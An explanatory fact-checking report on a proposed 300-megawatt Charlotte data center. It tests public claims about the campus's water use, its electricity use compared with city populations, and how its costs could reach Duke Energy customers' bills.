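Han and colleagues describe two more cases that can be compared with the Charlotte forecast. The first is a technology company's campus in Iowa that cools with outdoor air and adds evaporation in hot weather. The company reported that it evaporated 0.19 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2022. Including water that went to the sewer, the campus withdrew an average of about 1,600 gallons a day per megawatt that year. The researchers estimated the peak day at about 7,200 gallons per megawatt, using the campus's monthly records and a standard adjustment from months to days.

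The other is a campus in Leesburg, Virginia. As of April 2024, the town had allocated it 1.23 million gallons a day, nearly the same as staff's figure for PowerHouse. The researchers estimated the campus's computing load at 126 megawatts from the size of its backup generators, so the allocation is about 9,800 gallons a day per megawatt. The campus may never use its full allocation.

| Site or area | Year | Kind of figure | Cooling | Gallons a day per MW | Source |
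|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest City, NC (30 MW) | 2024 | Annual average | Not reported | 380 | WFAE |
| Potomac basin (5,400 MW) | 2025 | Annual average | Mixed, about 40% air only | 800 | ICPRB |
| Iowa campus | 2022 | Annual average | Outdoor air, evaporation in hot weather | 1,600 | Han and colleagues |
| Loudoun Water's data centers (about 4,000 MW) | 2024 | Measured peak day | Mixed, much of it dry | 2,716 | Han and colleagues |
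| **PowerHouse Charlotte (300 MW)** | Not yet open | Forecast peak day | Not published | **4,000** | City staff |
| Iowa campus | 2022 | Estimated peak day | Outdoor air, evaporation in hot weather | 7,200 | Han and colleagues |
| Potomac basin, highest sites | Recent | Peak | Evaporative | 8,500 | ICPRB |
| Leesburg, VA (about 126 MW) | 2024 | Allocation | Not reported | 9,800 | Han and colleagues |

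PowerHouse's 4,000 gallons is far above the annual averages but in the middle of the peak figures. It is about one and a half times Loudoun's measured peak, which includes many dry-cooled buildings, and less than half the peak at the basin's most water-intensive sites. At those sites' peak rate, a 300-megawatt campus would use about 2.6 million gallons a day.

The forecast looks lower still next to company reports. For the twelve companies whose 2024 reports Han and colleagues used, average withdrawals ranged from 490 to 11,500 gallons a day per megawatt. Seven averaged more than 4,000, which is what staff expect PowerHouse to take on its heaviest day. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to assume some companies' US share or the fraction of water they evaporated, and because the companies' figures are per megawatt of power used while PowerHouse's is per megawatt of capacity.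 Still, nothing in these records suggests that 1.2 million gallons a day is too high for a 300-megawatt campus that evaporates water in summer, though it would be far too high for one that uses only dry cooling.

### "Up to 5 million gallons a day"

In its coverage of the Charlotte hearing, Bisnow wrote that large data centers can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, citing the Brookings Institution, a think tank. NHPR's *Nottingham's 12-month moratorium on data center construction heads to a town vote* gave the same figure in covering Nottingham, New Hampshire, a town of about 5,200 where the planning board backed the moratorium. The article cited the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a nonprofit, and compared the amount to the daily use of a town of up to 50,000 people.

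Neither outlet named a data center that had used 5 million gallons in a day or said whether the figure was for an average day or the hottest day. *Fact-checking Florida governor candidate James Fishback on AI data center water* (Putterman, 2026) also includes the claim, and gives 300,000 to 500,000 gallons for mid-sized data centers. The original source of the 5 million figure is unclear. These accounts may all go back to one estimate, so the repetition adds little support.

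None of the sites above averaged as much as 5 million gallons a day. Council Bluffs came closest, at 3 million in 2021. Google's site in The Dalles averaged 1.5 million in 2025, and the entire city, including Google, averaged less than 4 million. At the average water use per megawatt for data centers in the Potomac basin, a site would need 6,250 megawatts to use 5 million gallons a day, more than all the data centers in the basin combined.

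The claim is more plausible as a figure for peak daily use. Han and colleagues found that sites with cooling towers use about 2 to 2.5 times their daily average on the heaviest day. If Council Bluffs fit that pattern, it would have used 6 to 7.5 million gallons on its heaviest day in 2021. This estimate is inferred from an annual total rather than a daily reading.

Some planned sites have reserved more than 5 million gallons a day. The Indiana data center with an allocation of 8 million gallons a day is expected to average 4 million, according to its agreement with the local government. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is registered for more than 23 million gallons a day, but the company expects to average about 1.5 million, Richland Today reported. That average would still be more than three times as much as any existing Meta data center uses.

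A campus of PowerHouse's size probably could not use 5 million. Even at full power and cooled entirely by evaporation, it would need only about 3.7 million. A campus would have to run at about 400 megawatts, without dry cooling, to need 5 million.

Han and colleagues give a wider range, advising 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of water capacity for every 100 megawatts of computing load with evaporative cooling, or 1.5 to 7.5 million for 300 megawatts. The low end is a little above staff's forecast. The high end is about double the 3.7 million, perhaps because the researchers multiplied a high annual average by a peak ratio and included a safety margin. It is a planning figure and a poor guide to what a meter in Charlotte would record.

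### The unbilled water in Fayetteville, Georgia

WHQR reported that several speakers on May 26 cited a data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, that had used 30 million gallons without paying and left its neighbors with low water pressure. Skibell (2026), in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*, had reported on May 7 that a campus near Atlanta took nearly 30 million gallons and got no bill until months later.

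The campus belongs to QTS, a data center company owned by the investment firm Blackstone. Fortune (2026) reported that the county water system wrote to QTS in May 2025 about two large connections that the utility had not been charging for. The letter described one meter as installed "without the knowledge or inspection" of the utility. Tom's Hardware reported that the county billed QTS $147,474 and did not fine it.

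Accounts differ on how long it took to use the 29 million gallons. TechRadar's *One of the biggest data center projects in the US* gave the period as 15 months, and Ubergizmo (2026) gave it as between 9 and 15. County officials cited in The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy* said about 15 million gallons of the total was six months of use through a single meter. Over 9 to 15 months, 29 million gallons averages between 64,000 and 106,000 gallons a day.

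County Administrator Steve Rapson now disputes the letter's wording. He told The Citizen that staff had inspected the meter when QTS installed it but wrongly believed a new electronic system was reading it. QTS paid once the county sent a bill. So the speakers in Charlotte were right that QTS did not pay for the water at first, but the evidence that it took the water without permission is weaker than the first reports suggested. The county has a reason to be generous to QTS, though, because the company brings its water system nearly $500,000 a year.

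Very little of the water was for cooling computers. The site had two concrete plants and, at peak, about 8,000 construction workers, and crews also used water to wash trucks and control dust. Some water was used to fill and test the cooling systems for the first time. QTS says its finished buildings recirculate their cooling water without evaporation, and that each will use about as much water as four households. No published meter readings confirm that yet. The Fayetteville case is therefore about billing and construction, and the 30 million gallons can't be used to predict what PowerHouse will need once its servers are running.

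The link to low water pressure is unproven. Tom's Hardware called the data center the cause, but county officials told The Citizen they had found no evidence of widespread pressure problems from the construction. Rapson said the resident who complained had trouble with a private well, which the county system doesn't supply. Officials monitored pressure near the subdivision and found no problem, but they installed the equipment after the complaints, so it couldn't have recorded an earlier drop.

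QTS's unbilled water use was probably too small to lower pressure across the county. It averaged at most 0.6 percent of the about 17.3 million gallons the system produces each day. A large draw through a nearby main could still lower pressure on one street for a few hours, and a monthly or yearly total wouldn't show it.

### Water used at power plants

All the figures so far are for water that data centers take on site. The power plants that supply their electricity also use water, mostly by evaporating it for cooling. They generally draw it from rivers and lakes, so it doesn't take up capacity in a city's pipes, but the water that evaporates doesn't return to the river or lake.

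Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers withdrew 25 to 29 billion gallons of water for on-site use in 2024 and evaporated 19 to 23 billion. If water use per unit of computing energy hasn't improved, data centers will evaporate 29 to 39 billion gallons in 2026. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, projected a total of up to 74 billion gallons a year by 2028, according to The BayNet's *As Data Centers Multiply In The Chesapeake Region, Water Use Increases Too*.

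Estimates of the water used to generate data centers' electricity are less certain. Worldwide, electricity generation accounts for about two-thirds of the water that data centers consume and on-site cooling for about a quarter, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. If the same proportions held in the United States, power plants would have evaporated 50 to 60 billion gallons of water generating electricity for data centers in 2024.

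Another way to estimate it is from the Catawba Nuclear Station near Charlotte, which uses about 0.54 gallons per kilowatt-hour, according to the Catawba Riverkeeper. At that rate, the 183 billion kilowatt-hours that US data centers used in 2024 would take about 99 billion gallons. Both results are estimates, not measurements. Gas plants, wind and solar use less water than a nuclear plant, but counting evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs could make the total much higher.

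At Catawba's rate, generating a constant 300 megawatts for PowerHouse would take about 3.9 million gallons of water a day, roughly 20 to 30 times the 120,000 to 200,000 gallons a day the campus itself might average over a year. The gap would be smaller if Duke Energy met more of the demand with gas or solar power, or if PowerHouse evaporated water for more of the year.

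## Does 300 megawatts equal the power used by 750,000 people?

A resident told the Charlotte council on May 26 that a 300-megawatt data center would use enough energy to power a city of 750,000 people, WSOC-TV reported. A city that size would fall between Nashville and Seattle in population, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026). At North Carolina's average rate of electricity use per person, it would need about 1,060 megawatts around the clock, more than three times what PowerHouse would use at 300 megawatts. The claim is closer to correct if it counts only the electricity people use at home, but 750,000 is still too high for North Carolina.

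Dividing 300 megawatts by 750,000 people gives 400 watts each, or 3,504 kilowatt-hours a year. The claim is therefore correct only if each resident accounts for about that much electricity and the campus runs at its full 300 megawatts day and night. The calculations below use federal data to test the first condition and at first assume the second, which is harder to check.

### How much electricity one person accounts for

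US homes bought 1,515 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The country had 341.8 million people that July, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). That is 4,432 kilowatt-hours per person a year, or an average of 506 watts. At that rate, 300 megawatts would meet the home electricity use of about 593,000 people.

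People in North Carolina use more electricity at home. The state's 5,067,762 residential customers used an average of 1,015 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. That is 61.7 million megawatt-hours a year, or 5,585 kilowatt-hours for each of the state's 11.05 million people. At that rate, 300 megawatts would cover the home use of about 471,000 people. EIA's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025) attributes the Southeast's higher use to summer air conditioning and to electric heating, which is more common there than gas.

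Besides homes, a city has offices, shops, hospitals, schools, water pumps and usually some factories. Homes buy only 37 percent of the electricity sold in the United States. Customers of all kinds in North Carolina bought 136.9 million megawatt-hours in 2024, according to EIA's *North Carolina Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). That is 12,387 kilowatt-hours per person, or an average of 1,414 watts. At that rate, 300 megawatts would equal the electricity use of a population of about 212,000.

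| What the figure includes | Year | kWh per person per year | Constant watts per person | People matched by 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's claim, worked backwards | – | 3,504 | 400 | 750,000 |
| Homes only, US | 2025 | 4,432 | 506 | 593,000 |
| Homes only, North Carolina | 2024 | 5,585 | 638 | 471,000 |
| Homes and commercial customers, US | 2025 | 8,802 | 1,005 | 299,000 |
| All customers, US | 2025 | 11,872 | 1,355 | 221,000 |
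| **All customers, North Carolina** | 2024 | 12,387 | 1,414 | **212,000** |

A state average includes factories outside city limits, so it may overstate how much power a city of offices and apartments uses. The row for homes and commercial customers excludes industry, and by that measure 300 megawatts still equals the power used by only about 299,000 people.

The resident's figure of 750,000 people would be about right for home use in some other states. Homes in Illinois use an average of 693 kilowatt-hours a month, and 300 megawatts would cover the home use of about 744,000 people there. In New York, where the average is 571, it would cover more than a million. The figure is wrong for Charlotte, and for the total electricity use of any city near the national average.

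Even on the strictest comparison, the campus would be a very large electricity customer. Running constantly at 300 megawatts, it would use about 1.9 percent as much electricity as all North Carolina customers bought in 2024. Charlotte had 964,784 residents in 2025. If the city's electricity use per resident, including use by businesses, matches the state average, the campus would add about 22 percent to the city's use.

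### Fayetteville's utility as a check

State and national averages might not fit a particular city. Fayetteville, North Carolina, provides a check because the city owns its electric utility and publishes the total load. The Fayetteville Public Works Commission (PWC) has 86,466 customers and an average load of 228 megawatts, according to its *Electric Service*. The customers are 76,296 homes, 10,148 businesses and other non-residential users, and 22 industrial users, including a Goodyear tire plant that the utility calls the state's largest manufacturing plant. *PWC at a Glance* (2026) gives annual sales of 2 million megawatt-hours, which also works out to an average of 228 megawatts.

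The load is 2.64 kilowatts per customer. At that rate, 300 megawatts would serve about 114,000 customers in the same mix, nearly a third more than the utility has.

The utility's 76,296 homes probably have about 166,000 people in them, since North Carolina has about 2.2 residents for every residential electric account. Scaling that up from 228 megawatts to 300 gives 219,000 people, close to the 212,000 from the state average. The utility says it serves more than 250,000 people, but that total includes people who get only water or sewer service from it. Even if all 250,000 bought their electricity from the utility, 300 megawatts would match the power used by only about 329,000 people.

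At a May 18 hearing in Cumberland County, a developer described plans for a 225-megawatt data center. CityView, a local news site, noted that the Fayetteville utility's average load was 228 megawatts. The data center would nearly double the area's electricity use only if it ran at full power all the time, because 225 megawatts is the most it would draw, while 228 megawatts is what the utility's customers draw on average. Those customers' highest hourly demand in the 2025 fiscal year was 421 megawatts, on a January day.

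The PowerHouse comparison also depends on whether it uses average or peak demand. A utility needs enough power plants and lines for its busiest hour, when each Fayetteville customer's share of demand is 4.9 kilowatts. At that rate, 300 megawatts equals the demand of about 62,000 customers, not 114,000. The 114,000 figure is right for energy used over a year, which is what "enough energy to power a city" most naturally means. Neither comparison is close to a city of 750,000.

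### Homes, people and the numbers used elsewhere

In other disputes, people usually converted megawatts into homes, as Citizens Against Lysander Data Center did in its petition. In slides for the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, Masri and Kennedy used the same ratio for two North Carolina proposals, equating 300 megawatts at New Hill, near Raleigh, with 200,000 homes and 900 megawatts at Kingsboro, in Edgecombe County, with 600,000 homes. In *Testimony on ZTA 26-01 Data Center Commercial Uses*, Greenfield (2026) equated a proposed one-gigawatt complex in Dickerson, Maryland, with roughly 750,000 homes.

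The highest number of homes came from East Fishkill, New York. The state's grid operator was studying a 1,000-megawatt connection for a data center there, though no developer had applied to the town to build one. Mike Schade, a candidate for the county legislature, cited the Times Union newspaper when he told the town board that the data center could need as much electricity as about 800,000 homes. Caracappa's *Dear ALBB*, a post on a local news blog, includes his statement.

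Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026), a guide for local governments around Raleigh, includes more of its calculation. It converts 300 megawatts running around the clock into 2.6 terawatt-hours (2.6 million megawatt-hours) a year, and equates that to the electricity used by roughly 250,000 US homes. The lowest estimate is in UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina's data center boom is reshaping the state's energy environment*, which cites an estimate by John Gajda, an engineering professor at NC State University, that a 300-megawatt data center could use as much energy as 30,000 homes.

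The table compares each claim with the number of homes the same capacity would supply if the site ran at full power and each home used the 2024 state average. The Central Pines comparison uses the 2024 national average instead.

| Place and capacity | Homes claimed | Constant kilowatts per home implied | Homes at the 2024 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysander, NY, 300 MW | 200,000 | 1.50 | 384,000 |
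| East Fishkill, NY, 1,000 MW | 800,000 | 1.25 | 1,278,000 |
| Dickerson, MD, 1,000 MW | 750,000 | 1.33 | 786,000 |
| Kingsboro, NC, 900 MW | 600,000 | 1.50 | 647,000 |
| New Hill, NC, 300 MW | 200,000 | 1.50 | 216,000 |
| Central Pines guide, 300 MW | 250,000 | 1.20 | 254,000 (US) |
| Tarboro, NC, 300 MW | 30,000 | 10.00 | 216,000 |

Every claim is lower than the full-power figure, so none of these speakers exaggerated the number of homes. The Maryland and North Carolina opponents were within about 8 percent. The New York claims are much too low, probably because people used a national or southern household average. A home in New York uses a little over half as much electricity as one in North Carolina, so the same data center equals many more New York homes. The Lysander petitioners, who didn't explain their figure of 200,000, may instead have assumed that the site would average about half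 its capacity, which would make their figure almost exactly right.

The Tarboro figure implies that a home draws 10 kilowatts constantly, about seven times the state average. Gajda may have been thinking of a home's peak draw, or someone may have dropped a zero from 300,000 homes, which would each draw a plausible 1 kilowatt.

The conversions are wrong more often when they convert homes to people. Masri and Kennedy equated New Hill's 200,000 homes with a city of 400,000, or two people per home, close to the state's 2.2. But they equated Kingsboro's 600,000 homes with a city of 800,000 to 1 million, or as few as 1.3 people per home, and named Charlotte as an example. At the state's average rate, Charlotte would need nearly 1,400 megawatts, not 900. Multiplying homes by household size also gives only the number of people whose electricity use at home would equal the data center's. Calling that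 number "a city" leaves out the electricity the city uses outside its homes.

The resident in Charlotte may have arrived at 750,000 by multiplying the Central Pines guide's figure of 250,000 homes by three people per home. No record shows that the resident used the guide, but its figure is for a data center of the same size, and it came out in January, four months before the hearing. The country has about 2.4 people per residential account, which would give 600,000 people instead, in line with the national figure for home use.

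The other possible source is the Axios figure of 750,000 homes for one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), which Greenfield had also used in March. Coincidentally, one gigawatt is about what a whole city of 750,000 people uses, since the national average for all customers works out to about 738,000 people per gigawatt.

### Capacity and actual use

The calculations so far assume that PowerHouse would draw 300 megawatts every hour of the year. A site's capacity is the most it can draw. Its average draw is lower because it uses less power in an average hour than in its busiest hour, and even the busiest hour may not reach the capacity it reserved.

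People often use "load factor" for both average demand as a share of peak demand and average demand as a share of capacity. In an example from Tyler Norris, an energy researcher, a data center's peak demand is 80 percent of its rated capacity and its average demand is 90 percent of that peak, so on average it uses 72 percent of its capacity. For PowerHouse, with a capacity of 300 megawatts, that would mean a peak of 240 megawatts and an average of 216. A utility could truthfully report a load factor of 90 percent, and a reader who multiplied 300 by 0.9 would get an average of 270 megawatts instead of 216.

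Norris quotes Duke Energy's 2024 testimony to state regulators that data centers operate "at a consistent load factor" every hour of the year. That may well be true, but a campus that drew a steady 150 megawatts out of 300 would also have a consistent load factor, so the testimony isn't evidence that data centers run near capacity.

Public meter data on this are scarce. Norris cites a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that very few companies disclose how much electricity their data centers use. In a paper filed with Missouri regulators, Charles River Associates' *Data Center Load Considerations* (2025), the consulting firm names the lack of comparable past loads as a source of uncertainty in forecasts. ACEEE, an energy efficiency research group, calls utilities' forecasts for large new customers opaque and possibly "substantially overstated". Most of the percentages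 in circulation are therefore assumptions or contract terms, not measurements:

- Utilities' forecasts imply a load factor of 96 percent for new demand, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically high load factors'*. John Wilson of Grid Strategies, the consulting firm that did the analysis, called that unrealistic, because even AI data centers need downtime for maintenance.
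- E3 (2026), a consulting firm, used 85 percent to convert a national forecast of data centers' energy use into megawatts. The paper was for CloudHQ, a data center developer.
- Some utilities' large-load tariffs, which are special contract terms for very large customers, include a load factor among the conditions that define who is covered. Kahrl and Frick (2026), in *Speed to Power*, list 60 percent at a Kentucky cooperative, 75 percent at Dominion Energy Virginia and 85 percent at Florida Power & Light.

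These all appear to be load factors in the narrower sense, average use divided by the site's own peak, so the share of reserved capacity in use could be lower. The tariff conditions are the most useful of the three because utilities wrote them for actual customers, but a threshold shows only what a utility expects. Data centers use power much more steadily than a city does; Fayetteville's average load, for example, is 54 percent of its peak. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) indirectly supports this. Utilities expect electricity use to grow by 5.7 percent a year and peak demand by 3.7 percent, and the firm thinks the steadiness of data centers partly explains the gap.

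A data center's highest actual draw is also likely to be lower than its reserved capacity. Norris points out that operators install spare equipment so that one failure doesn't take down a service, and that chips rarely reach the maximum power on their labels. Companies also reserve more than they need at first, because getting more from the utility later can take years. Norris says training an AI model might keep servers about 80 percent busy, compared with 40 to 60 percent for answering users' requests. Those percentages measure computing and can't be applied directly to electricity, since idle servers and cooling equipment still draw power.

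### When PowerHouse could reach 300 megawatts

PowerHouse may not draw its full 300 megawatts for years. Town Lane and PowerHouse Data Centers said in 2024 that the site would get 15 megawatts of temporary power from a neighboring substation in the last quarter of 2026, and 300 megawatts by April 2027. At the state's average for all customers, a town of about 11,000 people uses 15 megawatts.

The utility connection should be ready in April 2027, and tenants will then install their own equipment. PowerHouse Data Centers' *PowerHouse Charlotte Project Team Currently Developing Huge Site* (2025) gives the same month for switching on the new substation and describes four buildings in two phases (the 2024 announcement had five). Baxtel's *PowerHouse*, an entry in an industry directory, lists three steps of power delivery: 150 megawatts in 2026, 100 in 2027 and 100 in 2028. The first step conflicts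 with the developer's 15 megawatts for that year, so the schedule is probably out of date, but a gradual increase is normal. According to Kahrl and Frick, planners adjust forecasts for the time a project takes to reach its requested capacity and for the chance that it opens late or never opens.

It is also unclear whether the 300 megawatts is for the computers alone or the whole site. The developer's 2024 announcement calls it "critical power", which suggests the computers alone, but elsewhere calls it just "secured power". Suppose cooling and other equipment add 20 percent to the computers' power use. If the 300 megawatts is for the computers alone, the site's maximum would be 360 megawatts. If it is for the whole site, the computers would get about 250 megawatts.

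The next table repeats the comparison at lower average draws, using North Carolina's rates.

| Average draw | Assumption | People matched, all electricity | People matched, homes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | Full capacity all year | 212,000 | 471,000 |
| 255 MW | 85 percent of capacity | 180,000 | 400,000 |
| 216 MW | 72 percent, as in Norris's example | 153,000 | 339,000 |
| 150 MW | Half of capacity | 106,000 | 235,000 |

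Once tenants have filled the buildings, an average draw of 72 to 85 percent of capacity seems a reasonable guess. The campus would then use as much power as a city of 150,000 to 180,000 people. If the 300 megawatts is for computers only, the same percentages of 360 megawatts would equal the power used by a city of 183,000 to 216,000.

If the site grew to 500 megawatts and ran constantly at that level, it would use as much electricity as the homes of about 784,000 people in North Carolina, so the resident's number would be roughly right for home use. It would match the total electricity use of a city of about 354,000 people.

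## How a data center's costs could reach Charlotte electricity bills

A campus that uses as much electricity as a city of 150,000 people adds to both Duke Energy's costs and its revenue. Other customers' bills go up if the added cost is more than the added revenue, and down if it is less. Press accounts of Charlotte's May debate include no figure for what data centers might add to bills, and Duke, which could have offered one, did not attend the May 11 meeting. Duke was asking the state to raise household rates by about 18 percent, but that request covered all of its costs, so the effect of data centers can't be separated out from it.

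### How the state sets electricity rates

Duke Energy Carolinas, the Duke subsidiary that serves Charlotte, has a monopoly in its territory, so the North Carolina Utilities Commission decides what it can charge.

The commission starts with the total the company can collect in a year. This covers fuel, wages, maintenance, taxes and depreciation, plus a return on the rate base, which is the value of the plants, lines and other equipment that customers haven't finished paying for. In November the commission approved a rate base of about $25.7 billion, with shareholders financing 53 percent and earning 9.8 percent a year on that share, according to secwatch.observer's *NCUC approves Duke Energy Carolinas and Progress rate settlements with 9.8% ROE* (2026), an automated summary of Duke's securities filing. At that rate, shareholders earn about $1.3 billion a year. On the same terms, a new $1 billion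 power plant would earn them about $52 million a year, and customers would also pay its interest, taxes, depreciation and running costs.

Duke therefore profits from building, and data centers give it more to build. It made a profit of $4.9 billion in 2025 and expected to make more as data centers arrived, according to WFAE's *Duke Energy made $4.9 billion in profits last year* (2026).

The commission then divides the total among households, businesses and large industrial users, a step called cost allocation. The cost of a substation that serves one factory is easy to assign. The cost of a power plant that serves everyone is harder to assign, because there are several defensible ways to divide it. Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 megawatts, while a group of households draws 100 megawatts at the busiest hour and averages 50 over the year. If the commission divides the plant's cost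 by demand in the busiest hour, each pays half, but if it divides the cost by energy used over the year, the data center pays two-thirds.

Finally, the commission sets rates to recover each group's share of the costs. Households pay mostly by the kilowatt-hour, while large users also pay a demand charge based on the most power they draw or reserve. Because Duke Energy Carolinas charges households the same rates across its North Carolina territory, a data center in another county could affect Charlotte bills as much as one in University City. A moratorium in Charlotte alone therefore offers residents little protection against higher bills.

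### How a large customer can push bills up or down

New power plants are the largest data center cost that could reach Charlotte bills. Duke needs enough capacity for its customers' highest demand plus a reserve. The North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) let Duke keep planning for a 22 percent reserve by 2031, according to its November press release on the company's long-term plan. With that reserve, 300 megawatts of new peak demand would require 366 megawatts of plants or batteries. Customers have already paid off part of the cost of Duke's older plants, so power from a new one can cost more than the current average.

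Transmission upgrades could also add to bills. Duke can easily charge a campus for a line built only for it, but a new load can also force upgrades to distant lines that other customers use. Duke included three unnamed connection projects for large users, worth $173.2 million, in its 2026 rate request. It removed them as part of a July settlement, WSOC-TV reported, but can ask customers to pay for them in a later case. At the approved return, the projects would earn shareholders about $9 million a year. Even if interest, taxes and depreciation doubled that amount, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would probably pay well under a dollar a month for them. The three projects are a small part of what Duke may build for data centers, but few others have an available dollar figure.

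Fuel costs reach bills more quickly, because Duke adjusts its fuel charge between rate cases. When demand is high, Duke runs more expensive plants or buys power from other utilities, and all its customers share the cost. After extreme cold in January and February, Duke bought power from neighboring utilities and asked to pass the cost into rates from June 1 (Duke Energy, 2026). The weather caused that increase, but a data center running through a cold morning adds to the power Duke must generate or buy.

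Customers can also end up paying for power plants that turn out not to be needed. Duke has to start building years before a data center opens, and the developer may cancel or use less power than it reserved. Under the rules in force before November, other customers could have had to cover the construction costs, according to WSOC-TV's *Data center companies agree with Duke Energy and customer advocates* (2026). The commission takes this risk seriously. In September it refused Duke permission for a gas turbine project, citing a "staggering" cost and uncertain need, according to DiGangi's *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over 'staggering' cost* (2026). It also faulted Duke for not establishing to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers.

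A data center could also lower other customers' bills. Many of a utility's costs, such as those of existing lines and plants, stay about the same when it sells more electricity, so a new customer who helps pay them leaves less for everyone else to pay. This is presumably the basis for Duke's statement to Axios that growth would mean lower costs than customers would otherwise face. The statement is true only if the new customer pays more than Duke spends to serve it.

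### An illustration with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are made up. A utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. It spends $600 million on plants and lines and $30 per megawatt-hour on fuel, for a total of $900 million. If everyone pays the same price, that price is $90 per megawatt-hour, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays $90.

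A data center then adds 2 million megawatt-hours of demand a year. Meeting that demand takes $60 million of fuel a year and new power plants that cost the utility $200 million a year. The data center pays for its fuel and contributes $40 million a year toward the existing plants and lines. The household's bill depends on how much the data center pays toward the new plants.

| Data center's payment toward the new plant | Its total payment | Cost left for other customers | Household's monthly bill | Change |
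|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, $200 million | $300 million | $860 million | $86 | –$4 |
| 80 percent, $160 million | $260 million | $900 million | $90 | None |
| Half, $100 million | $200 million | $960 million | $96 | +$6 |
| None, because it never opens | $0 | $1,100 million | $110 | +$20 |

In the last row, the utility saves the $60 million in fuel but still has to recover the full cost of the plant, so the bill rises the most.

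Charging the data center the same price as everyone else would not protect households here. The utility's total cost would be $1,160 million, spread over 12 million megawatt-hours, and the household would pay about $97. The data center would pay about $193 million but add $260 million in costs. If the utility had enough spare capacity to serve the data center without the new plant, charging everyone the same price would lower the household's bill to $80.

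A developer and a neighborhood group could make opposite claims about bills and both be right, if the developer had in mind a utility with spare generating capacity and the group had in mind one that had to build more. Duke is planning to build a lot of new capacity.

### What Duke asked for and what it got

In November 2025, Duke Energy Carolinas requested a rate increase that would collect $1 billion more from customers over two years, a 15 percent increase, according to Indiana University's *Duke Energy seeks higher rates, profits in NC despite soaring disconnections* (2025). Households would have paid about 18 percent more.

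Duke Energy cut its proposed rate increase for households to 11.6 percent in June, after objections from Attorney General Jeff Jackson and the Public Staff, the state agency that represents utility customers. Governor Josh Stein said the new figure was still too high (WFAE, *Duke Energy cuts proposed rate hike after objections from NC officials*, 2026). At the July hearings, one commissioner told the company, "I don't see how you can say that we're benefiting customers" (DiGangi, *Duke reduces rate hike request, still faces regulator pushback*, 2026).

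Later that month Duke and the Public Staff settled on a 9.5 percent rate increase over two years. Jackson refused to sign and said the increase was still too high for households, according to McDowell News' *Duke Energy, N.C. officials reach deal on rate hike*. Microsoft and two associations of large electricity users signed, Port City Daily (2026) reported.

On November 16 the commission approved an increase of about $496 million over two years, roughly half the original request. Duke estimates that a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month will pay $6.53 more a month in 2027 and another $4.66 a month in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026). Together, the two increases come to $11.19 a month by 2028, or about $134 a year.

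News reports disagree on the percentage increase. *Duke Energy rates are going up next year* (Turner, 2026) reported an average of 3.7 percent for residential customers, while *Duke Energy Rate Hike Approved by NC Utilities Commission* (Focal News, 2026) reported about 4.7 percent a year. The 3.7 percent figure is almost certainly the average for all customers. If $1 billion was a 15 percent increase, $496 million is 7.4 percent, or 3.7 percent a year. The July settlement for households matches the other figure, since 4.7 percent a year is about 9.5 percent over two years.

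Household rates are therefore rising faster than the average. If they had gone up by only 7.4 percent, the $11.19 would be a little under $9. According to Rawe, in *Duke Energy's N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase*, four advocacy groups that opposed the increase blamed the way the commission divided costs, which they said puts a disproportionate share of grid costs on households. The percentages don't prove this, because households may have been paying less than their share before, and a larger increase would correct that. Still, the gap of more than $2 a month comes from how costs were divided, and it is larger than any amount in the case that can be traced to data centers so far.

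The groups also objected to the 9.8 percent return. They had proposed 9.1 percent, which they said could have saved customers of Duke's two North Carolina utilities as much as $280 million.

Focal News reported that Duke argued it needed the money for infrastructure to keep up with population growth and demand from businesses, including manufacturers and data centers. Data centers already running can't explain much of that spending, since by Duke's count they make up less than 1 percent of its peak demand. Some of the spending may be for data centers that haven't opened, but Duke has not published a breakdown showing how much.

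WSOC-TV's *Data centers help ease Duke Energy's rate increase on residential customers* (2026) credits data centers for the smaller increase, but the evidence for that is thin. According to the station's July report, Duke reduced its request largely by accepting a lower return for shareholders, and it also removed the three large-load projects. The new rules for data centers may hold down future increases, but they apply mostly to future customers.

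Duke may wait until November 2028 to file its next base rate case, according to secwatch.observer. PowerHouse expects its full power connection in April 2027, so any effect on base rates that the commission didn't already include in the 2027 and 2028 increases would probably reach bills after that case, though fuel charges could change sooner.

### How much of the growth comes from data centers

The commission approved Duke's long-term resource plan on the same day as the new rates. The plan includes about 3,841 megawatts of new gas plants between 2030 and 2033, up to 2,300 megawatts of solar and up to 2,700 megawatts of additional batteries. Some coal plants will close later than the previous plan allowed. Duke can also spend up to $440 million on developing new nuclear plants, though the commission hasn't decided whether to let it build one.

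With a 22 percent reserve, the new gas plants alone could cover the peak demand of about ten campuses the size of PowerHouse. In its summary, the commission attributes the plan to growing demand for electricity but does not say how much of that demand comes from data centers.

Duke forecasts that data centers could reach about 10 percent of its electricity sales by 2030. If they account for about 1 percent now, they would make up more than half of the growth in sales unless total sales rose by more than about 22 percent. This is a rough estimate because the 1 percent is an assumption. Duke's figure for their current share was for peak demand, not sales.

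Projects waiting for power from Duke would need much more capacity than the company plans to build in North Carolina. On November 5 Duke reported 15.4 gigawatts of large projects in late stages of negotiation, of which 7.8 gigawatts had signed agreements, according to EconoTimes. The total includes factories as well as data centers, and Duke also serves customers in Florida and the Midwest. A signed agreement is better evidence than a request that a project will use the power, but the project may still not use it. How much of that risk falls on households depends on the contract.

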